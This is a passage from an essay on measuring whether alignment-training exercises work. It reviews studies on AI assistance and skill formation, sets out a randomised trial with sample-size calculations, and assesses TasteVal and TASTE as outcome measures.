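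Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect with fractions. In their better-controlled experiment, 585 adults practised with an AI assistant or alone, then solved a final set of problems without it. Those who had practised with the assistant solved 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for those who had practised alone (an effect of 0.20). Among the assistant's users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. These two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but here too people chose how to use the assistant.

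*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 124 people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could get AI help for a small penalty. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more. Once the analysis accounted for that share, how often they asked for help didn't predict improvement. Scores with the assistant also overstated how well people would do without it, so a programme can't use exercises completed with AI to judge what trainees have learned.

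Some evidence suggests the same pattern over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to elite contests. These are correlations, and users might turn to AI because they have stopped improving.

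The three experiments measured learning within about an hour, on the task people had just practised. None tested transfer to an unfamiliar problem weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that results in this literature vary a lot with how the interaction is designed. A cautious extrapolation for alignment exercises is to let AI handle chores such as installing software, and to have trainees commit to their own explanation before asking it anything.

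### A trial of alignment exercises

A randomised trial could replace many of these extrapolations with measurements. A programme would give qualified applicants a short research problem as a pretest, then randomly assign them to exercises or to an active control, such as spending the same hours reading alignment papers and discussing them with a mentor.

Three months later, everyone would spend two days on an unfamiliar problem, such as working out which of several models have planted goals. They could read papers and run experiments. Two graders who didn't know which group each person was in would score each report. The analysis would keep everyone who agreed to take the test in their original group, including those who had dropped out.

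The trial would need a firm policy on AI use. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. It would be simpler to give everyone the same coding agent, which is also how researchers now work, and to add a short supervised test without AI.

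The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*.

| True effect (*d*) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |

An effect of 0.3 would be a good result for transfer to an unfamiliar problem. Sala and colleagues report that detecting an effect of that size requires 175 people per group, and that the median group in cognitive-training experiments had only about 20.

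Alignment programmes have the same difficulty. ARENA's latest course had 26 finishers, so training 175 people would take about seven courses, or more than two years at the recent rate of about three a year. Splitting a single ARENA course in half would reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 standard deviations or larger, and splitting MATS's summer cohort of 120 would detect effects down to about 0.5. A serious trial would probably need several programmes to pool their applicants.

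If pretest scores had a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the final problem, adjusting for them would reduce the required sample to about 90 people per group. Unreliable grading would increase it. If only 60 per cent of the variation in final scores reflected real differences between people, an effect of 0.3 would look like 0.23, and without the pretest the trial would need about 290 people per group.

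Programmes could start with a simpler trial, randomly giving half their trainees an exercise sheet that names the method and the other half one that doesn't, then testing everyone a month later. Nobody would be denied a place, and results from successive courses could be combined. This would help programmes choose between exercises, but it wouldn't show whether exercises are better than doing something else.

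### TasteVal as an outcome measure

TasteVal is an attractive model for the final problem because it separates choosing experiments from coding. Each of its eight tasks gives the participant a question in machine learning, such as how to select training data, and up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. The participant describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without suggesting what to do next. The participant then designs another experiment.

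Jaffe and Sherburn compare participants by how much computing time they need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

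In a trial of training, these scores would have the advantage of being based on results, not graders' opinions. Jaffe and Sherburn also keep the tasks secret, so trainees couldn't practise them, but anyone running a trial would need their cooperation. The main obstacle is cost. An expert's attempt took a median of 67 hours and cost an average of $9,123, mostly in pay, so testing 350 people would cost about $3.2 million.

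The experts' results also varied widely, which makes a modest effect of training hard to detect. Some of this variation may come from learning to use the system. An automated monitor often rejected the experts' proposals, mostly for being too vague, and the rejection rate was 69 per cent lower in the last 10 hours of computing time than in the first 10. Trainees would need a practice session first, or the trial might measure how quickly they learned to write acceptable proposals.

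A larger concern is that TasteVal supplies the question and lets participants see a score after each attempt, so it mostly tests the design of experiments with clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of one strong model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance. A shortened version with a hidden score would test alignment trainees better, because they would have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

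Another part of the study suggests a much quicker measure. Jaffe and Sherburn had several models predict the score of the next experiment from the descriptions and scores of earlier ones. A trainee could make dozens of such predictions in an afternoon. This would test whether trainees understand what experiments are likely to show, but not whether they would think of a good one.

None of this tests how well people choose research questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer. It presents 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. A trial could easily use the pairs to test trainees before and after training. But the answer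 key is expert opinion, so a trainee who had adopted senior researchers' mistakes would also score well.
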